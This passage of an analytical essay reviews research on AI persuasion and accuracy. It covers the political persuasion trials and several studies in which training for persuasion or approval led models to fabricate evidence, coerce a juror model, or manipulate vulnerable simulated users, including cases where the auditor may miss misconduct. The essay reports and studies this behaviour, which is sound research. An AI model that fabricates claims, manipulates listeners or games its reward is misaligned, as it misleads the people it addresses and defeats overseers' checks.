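Other experiments help explain why the instruction mattered. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that AI reduces conspiracy beliefs mainly by supplying relevant counterevidence. Of the changes it tested, only telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments made the conversations much less effective. Listeners who respond to facts should be easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood if they can tell real facts from invented ones, but a fluent liar can use invented facts to persuade those who can't.

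*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about events that are still unfolding, before a large body of corrective evidence exists. The paper suggests that these theories may have equally little evidence behind them, so people may be easy to persuade by encouraging them to think critically and admit uncertainty. This favors caution more than truth, because the same appeal might weaken belief in a real conspiracy before anyone had found proof of it.

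### What the truth needs from listeners

The experiments differ in their subjects, models and measures, but true claims did best where listeners had help from a source other than the persuader. In Khan and colleagues' debates, this help came from an opposing debater and a program that checked quotations. The researchers limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge gets verified evidence.

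Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have neither. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. It describes how checking the model's claims could still give that person some protection, depending on how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person does the check wrong. For example, a check that catches 90% of false claims when done correctly would catch only 72% if the person did it correctly 80% of the time and otherwise caught nothing.

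An opponent can help even after the listener has made up her mind. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then talked to another AI that corrected the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew who had heard false claims and corrected them at once, while someone misled outside a study may never hear a correction.

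Feedback also helps by showing people which adviser to trust. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback were less likely to accept false answers than true ones on the early questions, but they didn't become more suspicious of a bad adviser later. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on financial or career advice often comes late, and that other causes may explain the outcome. For example, a person whose investment loses money can't easily tell whether the cause was bad advice or bad luck.

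### From true claims to good values

If true claims are easier to argue for, a persuasive claim is more likely to be true, but a listener may learn very little about the speaker from being persuaded. Suppose an AI argues for true and false claims equally often, and succeeds with 81% of the true ones and 71% of the false ones, the rates Jones and colleagues found. When it changes someone's mind, the chance that its claim is true is 81/(81 + 71), or 53%.

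Being persuaded is even weaker evidence about an AI's values. Suppose an aligned AI argues for the truth 95% of the time and a misaligned one does so 50% of the time. With the same success rates, the aligned AI would persuade 80.5% of listeners and the misaligned one 76%. If both kinds were equally common, being persuaded would raise the chance that the AI was aligned from 50% to only 51.4%.

Catching a false claim doesn't prove that the speaker meant to deceive, because it may have been an honest mistake. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the worst adviser had been instructed to mislead participants. They realised that it was often wrong, but on average they thought it about as likely that the adviser was mistaken as that someone had told it to mislead them.

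If true claims had a larger advantage over false ones in argument, a system's persuasiveness would be better evidence about its values, as long as misaligned systems kept arguing for falsehoods. But if those systems can choose what to argue for, a larger advantage also gives them a reason to stop, just as a debater that cares only about winning tells the truth when lying wouldn't help it win.

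## Whether the most persuasive models are the least accurate

A speaker can support a sensible conclusion with false claims, or a foolish one with true claims. The experiments on truth's advantage mostly compared true conclusions with false ones. Many political opinions, such as that Britain should build more nuclear power stations, aren't simply true or false, but researchers can still check the factual claims a persuader makes in support of them. If models become more persuasive by getting more of these claims wrong, that would be evidence for the pessimists' view.

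### How the trials worked

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports three experiments with adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The 42,357 participants took part 76,977 times in total, because some joined more than one experiment. Each time, the participant rated one of 707 political opinions from 0 to 100. Most then chatted, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to argue for that opinion. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

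To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that standard.

Two professional fact-checkers tested the method on 198 messages, and their average accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the AI's. That is good enough for comparing thousands of conversations, although all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o. The method also scores claims one at a time, so it would rate a misleading selection of true facts as fully accurate.

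### Training models to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training for persuasion. The more effective one used a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a reply will work:

1. They collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and recorded how far each listener's opinion moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuaded the listener would be.
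3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

If $h$ is the conversation so far, $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the possible replies and $R$ is the predicted persuasive effect, the participant reads

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{r_1,\dots,r_k\}} R(h, r)$$

Selecting the persuading model's replies with a reward model leaves the persuading model unchanged, unlike reinforcement learning on belief shift. If accuracy falls, the cause is therefore the selection of replies and not a change in the persuading model's values.

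The other method was fine-tuning models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. The table shows how each method changed persuasion and the share of accurate claims, in percentage points. It also compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently.

| Change | Models | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies | Two open Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
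| Reward model chooses replies | Four commercial models | +0.8 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Two open Llama models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Newer training by the developer | GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The smaller Llama model had the largest proportional gain. The reward model raised its persuasive effect by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which made it about as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

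Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that where these methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate, but the size of the loss varied widely. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about one claim in 45 and had no clear effect on the accuracy of the commercial models. The largest drop, between the two versions of GPT-4o, is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI may have changed many things at once, and the change that made the model more persuasive may not be the one that made it less accurate.

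### Asking for more facts

The researchers also gave the models one of eight prompts. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual listener added less than half a point on average.

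The prompt that asked for high-quality facts also lowered accuracy. The next table compares this prompt with the other seven, using results from the third experiment.

| | Extra claims per conversation | Persuasive effect, other prompts | Persuasive effect, facts prompt | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8 | 8.5 | 10.4 | −5 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 14 | 10.5 | 15.5 | −10 points |
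| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 18 | 11.8 | 15.4 | −16 points |
| Grok-3 | 22 | 9.0 | 11.8 | −28 points |

Models that added more claims lost more accuracy, but they didn't always become more persuasive. Grok-3 added the most claims and the most errors, but it gained about 3 points of persuasion while GPT-4.5 gained 5.

Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation (its "information density") was one of the best predictors of how persuasive it was. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all their conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. Participants' reports of how much they had learned showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on how GPT-4o counts claims.

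Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. The AI would make 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. A listener would therefore hear roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of 5 and 1, and would have to tell them apart.

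### Comparing one model with another

It doesn't follow that persuasive models are generally the inaccurate ones. The three experiments gave three different answers.

In the first, which compared 13 models, the more persuasive models were much more accurate. The smallest model moved opinions by 1.2 points, and 40% of its claims were accurate. GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.4 points, and 85% of its claims were accurate. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.93 between persuasive effect and share of accurate claims. Much of this correlation arises because very small models perform poorly on almost every task. Among the open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

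In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 was the most persuasive of five models and also the least accurate. It got 70% of its claims right, compared with 71% for the smaller Llama model and 83% for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

The third experiment compared four advanced models. The most accurate, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, was the least persuasive. But the least accurate, Grok-3, was only slightly more persuasive, and the newer GPT-4o was both more accurate and more persuasive than Grok-3.

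A model's accuracy depends more on how it became persuasive than on how persuasive it is. A model that is persuasive because it is large and capable will probably also be more accurate than a small one, but pushing a model to produce as many facts as possible will probably make it less accurate.

### Why accuracy falls

Accuracy may fall as persuasion rises because false claims persuade better than true ones, which is one of two main explanations. The pessimists' argument that a liar has more messages to choose from would suggest this.

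The other is that a model runs out of good facts. Suppose it uses its most reliable facts first, and $a_k$ is the chance that its $k$th claim is accurate. The accuracy of a conversation with $n$ claims is then

$$A(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k$$

which falls as $n$ rises, because each new claim is less reliable than the ones before. The newer GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation under most prompts, 78% of them accurate, and more than 25 under the facts prompt, 62% of them accurate. If those numbers were exactly 10 and 25, the accurate claims would rise from about 8 to about 15.5. Only about half of the 15 extra claims would be accurate.

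On this second explanation, listeners respond to the number of facts, and the model makes mistakes as a side effect of having to find so many.

Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* states that the findings "do not imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones". It says that models may run out of reliable facts, but that this is one possible explanation and needs more research.

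In every experiment, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost no gain. These results are evidence against the idea that false claims persuade better, but they aren't conclusive, because a model that makes many errors may also be a worse persuader in other ways.

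Second, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information. The model became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, so small an increase would barely change the model's measured persuasiveness.

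A third explanation is that some models are less cautious. A model that rarely checks how reliable its claims are will make more claims and more mistakes, even when it has plenty of reliable facts left. This might explain why, under the same ordinary prompts, the newer GPT-4o made about six more claims per conversation than the older one and was about 11 points less accurate. Carelessness about the truth would be more worrying than running out of facts, because it is closer to a bad character trait.

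To separate the first two explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of claims and their accuracy independently. They could prepare 30 verified facts for each side of an issue, along with 30 invented ones of similar length and detail. Each listener would be randomly assigned to hear 8 or 24 claims, either all true or half invented, and would be told afterwards which were false. If false claims persuade better, the half-invented sets should be more persuasive at both lengths. If only the number of claims matters, 24 true claims should work as well as 24 mixed ones, and a model with enough facts to draw on could be very persuasive without losing accuracy.

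Whether the most persuasive models are the least accurate may depend on the subject. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as good at arguing against them. There are usually plenty of true facts on both sides of a question about taxes or transport, but few that support the idea that the government sprays people with chemicals, so a persuader limited to true facts has less to use when its conclusion is false.

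### AI against expert persuaders

If persuasiveness depends on the number of facts, AI should have a large advantage over people, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their later study of expert persuaders, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners and used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows results from the three experiments on political attitudes, in percentage points.

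| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained with a tool that showed how well each conversation had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. After this training they made about 54% more claims, but their improvement of about 1 point could have been due to chance.

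The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made its replies as short and slow as theirs. The two were then equally persuasive, to the nearest tenth of a point. The restriction reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was.

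This supports the idea that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, but the restriction changed the speed and length of the replies as well as the number of claims. The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation either. The coached debaters made only about 4 or 5 claims per conversation but were as persuasive as an AI that made 12, so each of their claims seems to have been more effective.

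The accuracy results are less one-sided than the persuasion results. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An AI that out-persuades experts is therefore not necessarily less truthful than they are, and a listener who hears from an AI instead of a human campaigner may end up better or worse informed, depending on the model.

Listeners were poor at telling accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

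In this study, accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. In the third of the earlier experiments, by contrast, inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing. Neither result suggests that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. But if the later result is right, false claims persuade listeners about as well as true ones, and a persuader who cares only about winning has no reason to avoid them.

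### Raising money for charity

The study's fourth experiment applied the same kind of skill to charity fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

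Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's advantage didn't seem to last. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no detectable difference between those who had talked to the AI and those who had talked to a canvasser.

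Most people would endorse helping children, so the result is a clear example of great persuasive skill serving a good end. It fits Gorgias's claim that the skill works equally well for any purpose. It doesn't show that the model has good aims of its own, because the researchers chose the charity and told the model to raise money for it. A good cause also doesn't guarantee accurate claims. A fundraiser who said £1 would feed a child for a year might raise more for a real charity, but would be misleading the donor.

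### What accuracy costs a persuader

Even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, a model may be less persuasive when it is accurate because it has fewer claims to use. Suppose a model can cite 10 reliable facts in favour of a policy and could add 20 doubtful claims, half of which are false. If each claim moves a listener by 0.3 points, the reliable facts alone would move her by 3 points and all 30 claims would move her by 9, so the model would lose 6 points of persuasion by using only the reliable facts.

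The actual loss of persuasiveness is probably smaller. In the study of expert persuaders, going from 20 claims to 40 added only about as much persuasion as going from 10 to 20. The loss would also disappear if the model could look up 20 additional reliable facts. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy should therefore be weakest on subjects with plenty of good evidence, and strongest where evidence is scarce or supports the other side.

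The instructions that made a conversation most persuasive also tended to produce more false claims. Persuasion and accuracy are therefore not independent within a conversation, at least for the models and subjects in these trials. Because the researchers had told the models to persuade, the result shows what the models can do when instructed, not what they tend to do on their own.

### From accuracy to honesty

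A fact-check doesn't show whether a model believed its claims, so a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy doesn't establish one between persuasion and honesty. When GPT-4o got 9 or 10 of 25 claims wrong, it may have been repeating errors from its training, or it may have produced figures that it would have rejected if asked about them neutrally.

A model under pressure to supply 25 facts may also make some claims that it has no settled view about. It wouldn't believe these claims were false, but stating them as confidently as well-known facts could mislead the listener about how much it knows. Whether that is dishonest depends on whether the model is trying to mislead, which is hard to establish for a language model.

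Researchers could narrow down why a model makes false claims in a persuasive conversation by applying Ren and colleagues' test for lying to each one. If the model consistently accepted most of the claims, its errors would be honest, and better sources might fix them. If it consistently rejected them, it was lying to persuade. If its answers varied between attempts, it was probably guessing.

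## What models learn when they are rewarded for changing minds

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike the most effective training method in the political trials. If a developer rewards a model for changing minds and the model then lies more, persuasion and honesty are not independent under training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) rewarded models for answers that human raters would approve. They reported that people with a few minutes to check each answer then approved more answers, although barely more were correct. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) rewarded a chatbot for approval from simulated users. They found that even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful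 habits while treating everyone else properly.

The finding about human raters is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs in the code may explain much of it. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim.

In both studies, approval was a stand-in for something else, such as a correct answer or good advice. Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion itself.

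### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Their game uses records of 1,221 trials at London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. They trained on 1,121 of these and kept 100 for testing. A game has four steps:

1. The prosecutor, a small language model, reads a summary of the case and a numbered list of evidence. The juror, a larger model, sees the summary but not the list.
2. The prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words.
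3. The juror gives its probability that the defendant is guilty and explains what it found convincing or lacking.
4. After three rounds, the prosecutor's reward is the juror's final belief minus its starting belief, plus the small bonus for correct formatting.

Wei and colleagues ran 100 training updates, and the model made several attempts at each case.

The prosecutor's prompt told it to be honest about what it presented, but its reward did not depend on honesty. The juror's prompt said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that whatever it revealed was "always true". In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the law forbids the prosecutor to lie. The juror's prompt described that kind of prosecutor, but nothing stopped this one from lying.

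The juror had two versions. The neutral one started with a 50% belief in guilt. The stubborn one started at 10% and had instructions to discount rhetoric and hold out for specific, well-supported proof.

### What the training changed

Training raised the average belief shift in the stubborn juror from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The juror started at 0.1, so both trained models moved it to an average of 0.96, close to certainty.

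The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The count included only specific facts that appeared nowhere in the evidence, such as a named witness, a document or a date. It excluded unfair inferences and exaggerated paraphrases.

In one test case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in a room that Gutteridge unlocked. After the first round, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45%, explaining that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. In the second round, the smaller model cited a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the collection of trials ends in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

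In a forgery case, the juror was already 92% sure of guilt before the last round. The larger model then cited three numbered pieces of evidence that didn't exist, including a recorded confession. The model was still rewarded for every increase in the juror's certainty, whereas a human prosecutor might have stopped inventing evidence once a conviction looked safe.

The stubborn juror's scepticism led to more fabrication. By the end of training, the smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror questioned how strong the evidence was without questioning whether it existed, so the easiest way to satisfy it was to invent stronger evidence. A customer who demands a statistic from a salesman but never checks it may likewise encourage him to make one up.

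Training also made the models more likely to distort real evidence and to tell the juror what to believe, which Wei and colleagues call "belief coercion". For example, a model might announce that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Fabricated claims increased much more, partly because the strategy average counts fabrication once per game, whether the model invents one claim or ten.

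The trained models also fabricated more in two games they weren't trained on, one about persuading a buyer to view a house and one about nutrition advice. Both games require the models to persuade someone, so they don't test what the models do when they aren't asked to persuade.

### Which strategies worked on the juror

Training could have increased fabrication because only fabrication persuaded the juror, or because it was one of several methods that worked. Wei and colleagues recorded which of 42 strategies appeared in each of 8,800 games against the stubborn juror. They classed 31 strategies as aligned and 11 as misaligned.

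A simple comparison of games with and without a strategy could mislead. Suppose the juror usually ends at 0.9 when the police found the stolen goods on the defendant and at 0.4 when the evidence is thin. If the model invents evidence mainly in thin cases and raises the juror to 0.6, games with fabrication will still end lower on average than games without it. The researchers therefore compared each game with what was usual for that case and that set-up. If $y_i$ is the juror's final belief in game $i$, the adjusted value is

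$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i - \alpha_{c(i)} - \beta_{g(i)}$$

where $\alpha_{c(i)}$ is the effect of the model and prompt and $\beta_{g(i)}$ is the effect of the case. They adjusted the record of each strategy's use in the same way and then calculated the correlation between the two.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication had some of the strongest links with belief shift, but logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early piece of information as a reference point for what follows) also did well. An honest prosecutor could therefore have earned a good reward. Because the reward did not favour honest methods over dishonest ones, training could reinforce whichever successful methods the model found most easily.

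The correlations can't show that a strategy caused the belief shift, since a model often used several strategies in one game. The line between aligned and misaligned strategies is also debatable. The 31 aligned strategies include anchoring, time pressure and creating a sense of shortage. Some of these would count as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition because they exploit known biases. This classification problem doesn't affect the result for logical argument.

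Some of the successful methods may also work better on a language model than on a person. The juror had to write down a number between 0 and 1, and belief coercion often meant supplying that number. A human juror might be irritated to be told that she was now 98% certain.

### Whether the prosecutor knew it was inventing evidence

A confession note that appears just after the juror asks for one looks like a lie. Wei and colleagues tested whether the model recognised that the claim had no support, because the claim is deceptive only if it did.

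They collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training and tested models from each stage on them. In the direct test, the model read the case and the evidence and had to say whether the claim was true. In the in-role test, it reread the trial up to the turn where the claim appeared, and the judge then interrupted to demand a truthful answer about it. Accepting the claim suggests hallucination, while rejecting it suggests that the model could have recognized the claim as false.

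Fabricated claims from later in training were easier to recognise, presumably because they were more blatant. But when models were tested on the same set of claims, those from later in training recognised fewer fabrications. Models also did worse in the prosecutor's role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is deception and some is hallucination.

A model's answer to a later question is only indirect evidence of whether it lied while writing. A tired student may write a wrong date in an essay and correct it immediately when asked, without having lied. The models wrote out their reasoning before each argument, but that reasoning isn't conclusive either. In one example where the prompt had forbidden fabrication, the model listed the forbidden methods in its reasoning and said it would avoid them, yet planned to present a threatening letter that didn't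 exist. Williams and colleagues similarly found that training distorted their models' reasoning towards justifying whatever had earned a reward.

The inventions in the published examples were also suspiciously useful. Honest mistakes about the evidence should sometimes help the defence, but these helped the prosecution, and often supplied what the juror had said was missing. Even if the model didn't recognise them as false, their content seems to have depended more on what would persuade the juror than on the record. A person who spoke like this might not be lying, since she might never have considered whether her claims were true, but nobody should rely on them.

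### Attempts to keep the prosecutor honest

Wei and colleagues first gave the models definitions of all 42 strategies and told them not to use the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, these instructions reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one.

They then added fine-tuning on 614 clean games, in which the auditor, a model that checked transcripts for misaligned strategies, had found none. The reductions were 45% and 16% when the games came from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and 19% and 27% when they came from the model itself.

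When reinforcement learning began with the old reward, the models soon went back to misaligned strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. Similarly, a new employee who has read the company's code of conduct may follow it at first but stop if his pay depends only on his sales.

The next remedy changed the reward by subtracting a penalty:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k$$

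Here $x_k$ is 1 if the auditor finds misaligned strategy $k$ anywhere in the game, and 0 otherwise. Inventing a document therefore reduces the prosecutor's reward by the same amount as losing 30 percentage points of the juror's belief.

The table compares the results after training. Each cell gives the smaller model first.

| Training | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
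| Reward for belief shift only | up by more than 25% | +76% / +132% |
| Penalty and written guidance | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| Penalty, guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The penalty removed much of the persuasive gain the models could have made without it, but they still became more persuasive than at the start and used fewer misaligned strategies. Demonstrations from the stronger model improved both measures, perhaps by showing the models honest arguments they would have been slow to find by trial and error. Wei and colleagues report that the best results showed about the same balance of persuasion and good conduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

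After penalty training, the smaller model argued the case of the stolen clothes again. It relied on the constable's discovery, the locked room and the defendants' false denials, instead of inventing a confession as it had before. The juror's belief in their guilt rose to 35% after one round and 82% after two, which was enough to convict.

The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, such as fabrication and misrepresentation. This may be partly because of how the reward is calculated. If an invented document moves the juror 40 points further than the best honest argument, a prosecutor penalized 30 points still earns more than it would by arguing honestly. Inventing a second document adds no further penalty, because the penalty depends on whether the model fabricated, not how often. A penalty for each false claim might work better, though Wei and colleagues don't report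 trying one.

The last remedy was to teach the models to recognise fabrications. While training the models to persuade, the researchers also trained them to tell true from false in a mix of real evidence, paraphrases of it, versions with one detail made wrong, and the models' own inventions. The models became almost perfect at spotting inventions, but used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Penalty training improved the models' conduct without making them much better at spotting fabrications.

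If the models had fabricated evidence mainly because they didn't notice they were doing it, teaching them to notice should have helped much more. Their remaining fabrications are also harder to excuse as honest mistakes, because the models could recognise nearly everything they made up. As in the argument for the orthogonality thesis, knowing which evidence was real didn't give the prosecutor a reason to use only that evidence.

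### One model as juror and auditor

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as the juror, audited the transcripts and decided on the penalties, which could hide some misconduct. If the model didn't recognise a misleading tactic as misleading, the tactic would work on it as a juror and escape a penalty when it was the auditor. Training would then favour the tactic, and the published figures would count it as good behaviour.

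Earlier results support this worry. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of their training data, and this sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

To check the auditor, Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review its verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, but seeing the auditor's answers may have made them more likely to agree. The games came from models at the start of training and models trained with penalties, and none came from the models trained only to move the juror, whose behaviour is the main finding. For those models, the blatant examples are reassuring, because a reader needs no expertise to see that a surveillance video was not in the evidence.

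The team compared the remedies again with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the juror and got similar results. A prosecutor with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller ones. No person served as the juror, and all the models the team trained were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effects could be quite different in a real product.

The same model served as juror and auditor, but only the auditor had the list of evidence. With the list, the model could pick out invented evidence in the same kinds of arguments that convinced it as juror. A more intelligent juror without the list might also have believed that the handwritten note existed.

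### Selling, campaigning and posting

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied a less extreme kind of training and found much smaller changes. El and Zou had models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the winning messages, while a second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items for each task.

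In the abstract, they report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% means that the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of the time.

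The increases in harm are relative, and most start from low rates. The next table gives the share of messages in which a checking model found each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
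| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation was from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a real deterioration, but more than 95% of the trained model's posts still passed the check. When Llama was trained with text feedback on the same task, its disinformation fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular.

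Two of the three bargains also combine results from different training runs:

- In sales, the 6.3-point gain belongs to Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise belongs to Llama after text feedback, when the gain was 5.9 points.
- In elections, the 4.9-point gain belongs to Llama after text feedback, when disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%. The 22.3% and 12.5% rises belong to Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points.
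- On social media, all three figures belong to Qwen after text feedback.

In the correctly matched figures, harm still usually rose alongside success, but this doesn't show that the harm produced the success. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, the largest relative rise on that task, while its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a point. On social media, Llama gained popularity while its disinformation fell.

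El and Zou also report strong correlations between gains and harms in 8 of 10 comparisons. Each comparison covers one model before training and after each of two kinds of training, so it has at most three data points. If both kinds of training raise both measures, the correlation will be strongly positive almost automatically.

The measures are rough. The disinformation test only checks whether a message contains a number that wasn't in the source. It catches a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78, but it would miss a false accusation without numbers, and it would count a correct figure as disinformation if the model already knew it and the source didn't include it. Populist language, such as a promise to fight for the people, can be objectionable without being dishonest.

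The results also depend on the audience. The main simulated audience consisted of short character sketches, many apparently drawn from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou used a second audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the models gained at least as much in popularity on average. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Models can therefore become more persuasive to an audience without producing all of these harms, although which ones appear may depend on what that audience likes.

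The researchers also tested one result on people. They showed participants a sales pitch from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. This result is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people.

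Misrepresentation can explain very little of that improvement. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's total, or about 3 more per 1,000. Even if shoppers had chosen every one of those extra pitches, they would account for less than half a point of the roughly 6-point gain. Unless the check missed most of the deception, the model mainly learned to write more appealing pitches that were no less accurate than before.

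It is hard to know why the prosecutors changed so much more than the salesmen. One likely reason is that the stubborn juror asked for proof that the real evidence often couldn't provide, while the shopper choosing between two phone cases asked for nothing in particular. The prosecutors also went through many rounds of trial and error, while the salesmen mostly imitated the better of two messages they had already written.

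### Whether the fault lies in persuasion or in the reward

Wei and colleagues describe a trade-off between success and alignment, as do El and Zou. One explanation is that the trade-off is inherent in persuasion, since a speaker who will say anything has more messages to choose from. The other is that the reward creates it, since a developer who rewards a model only for shifting beliefs is rewarding it for doing so by any means, whether or not she intends to.

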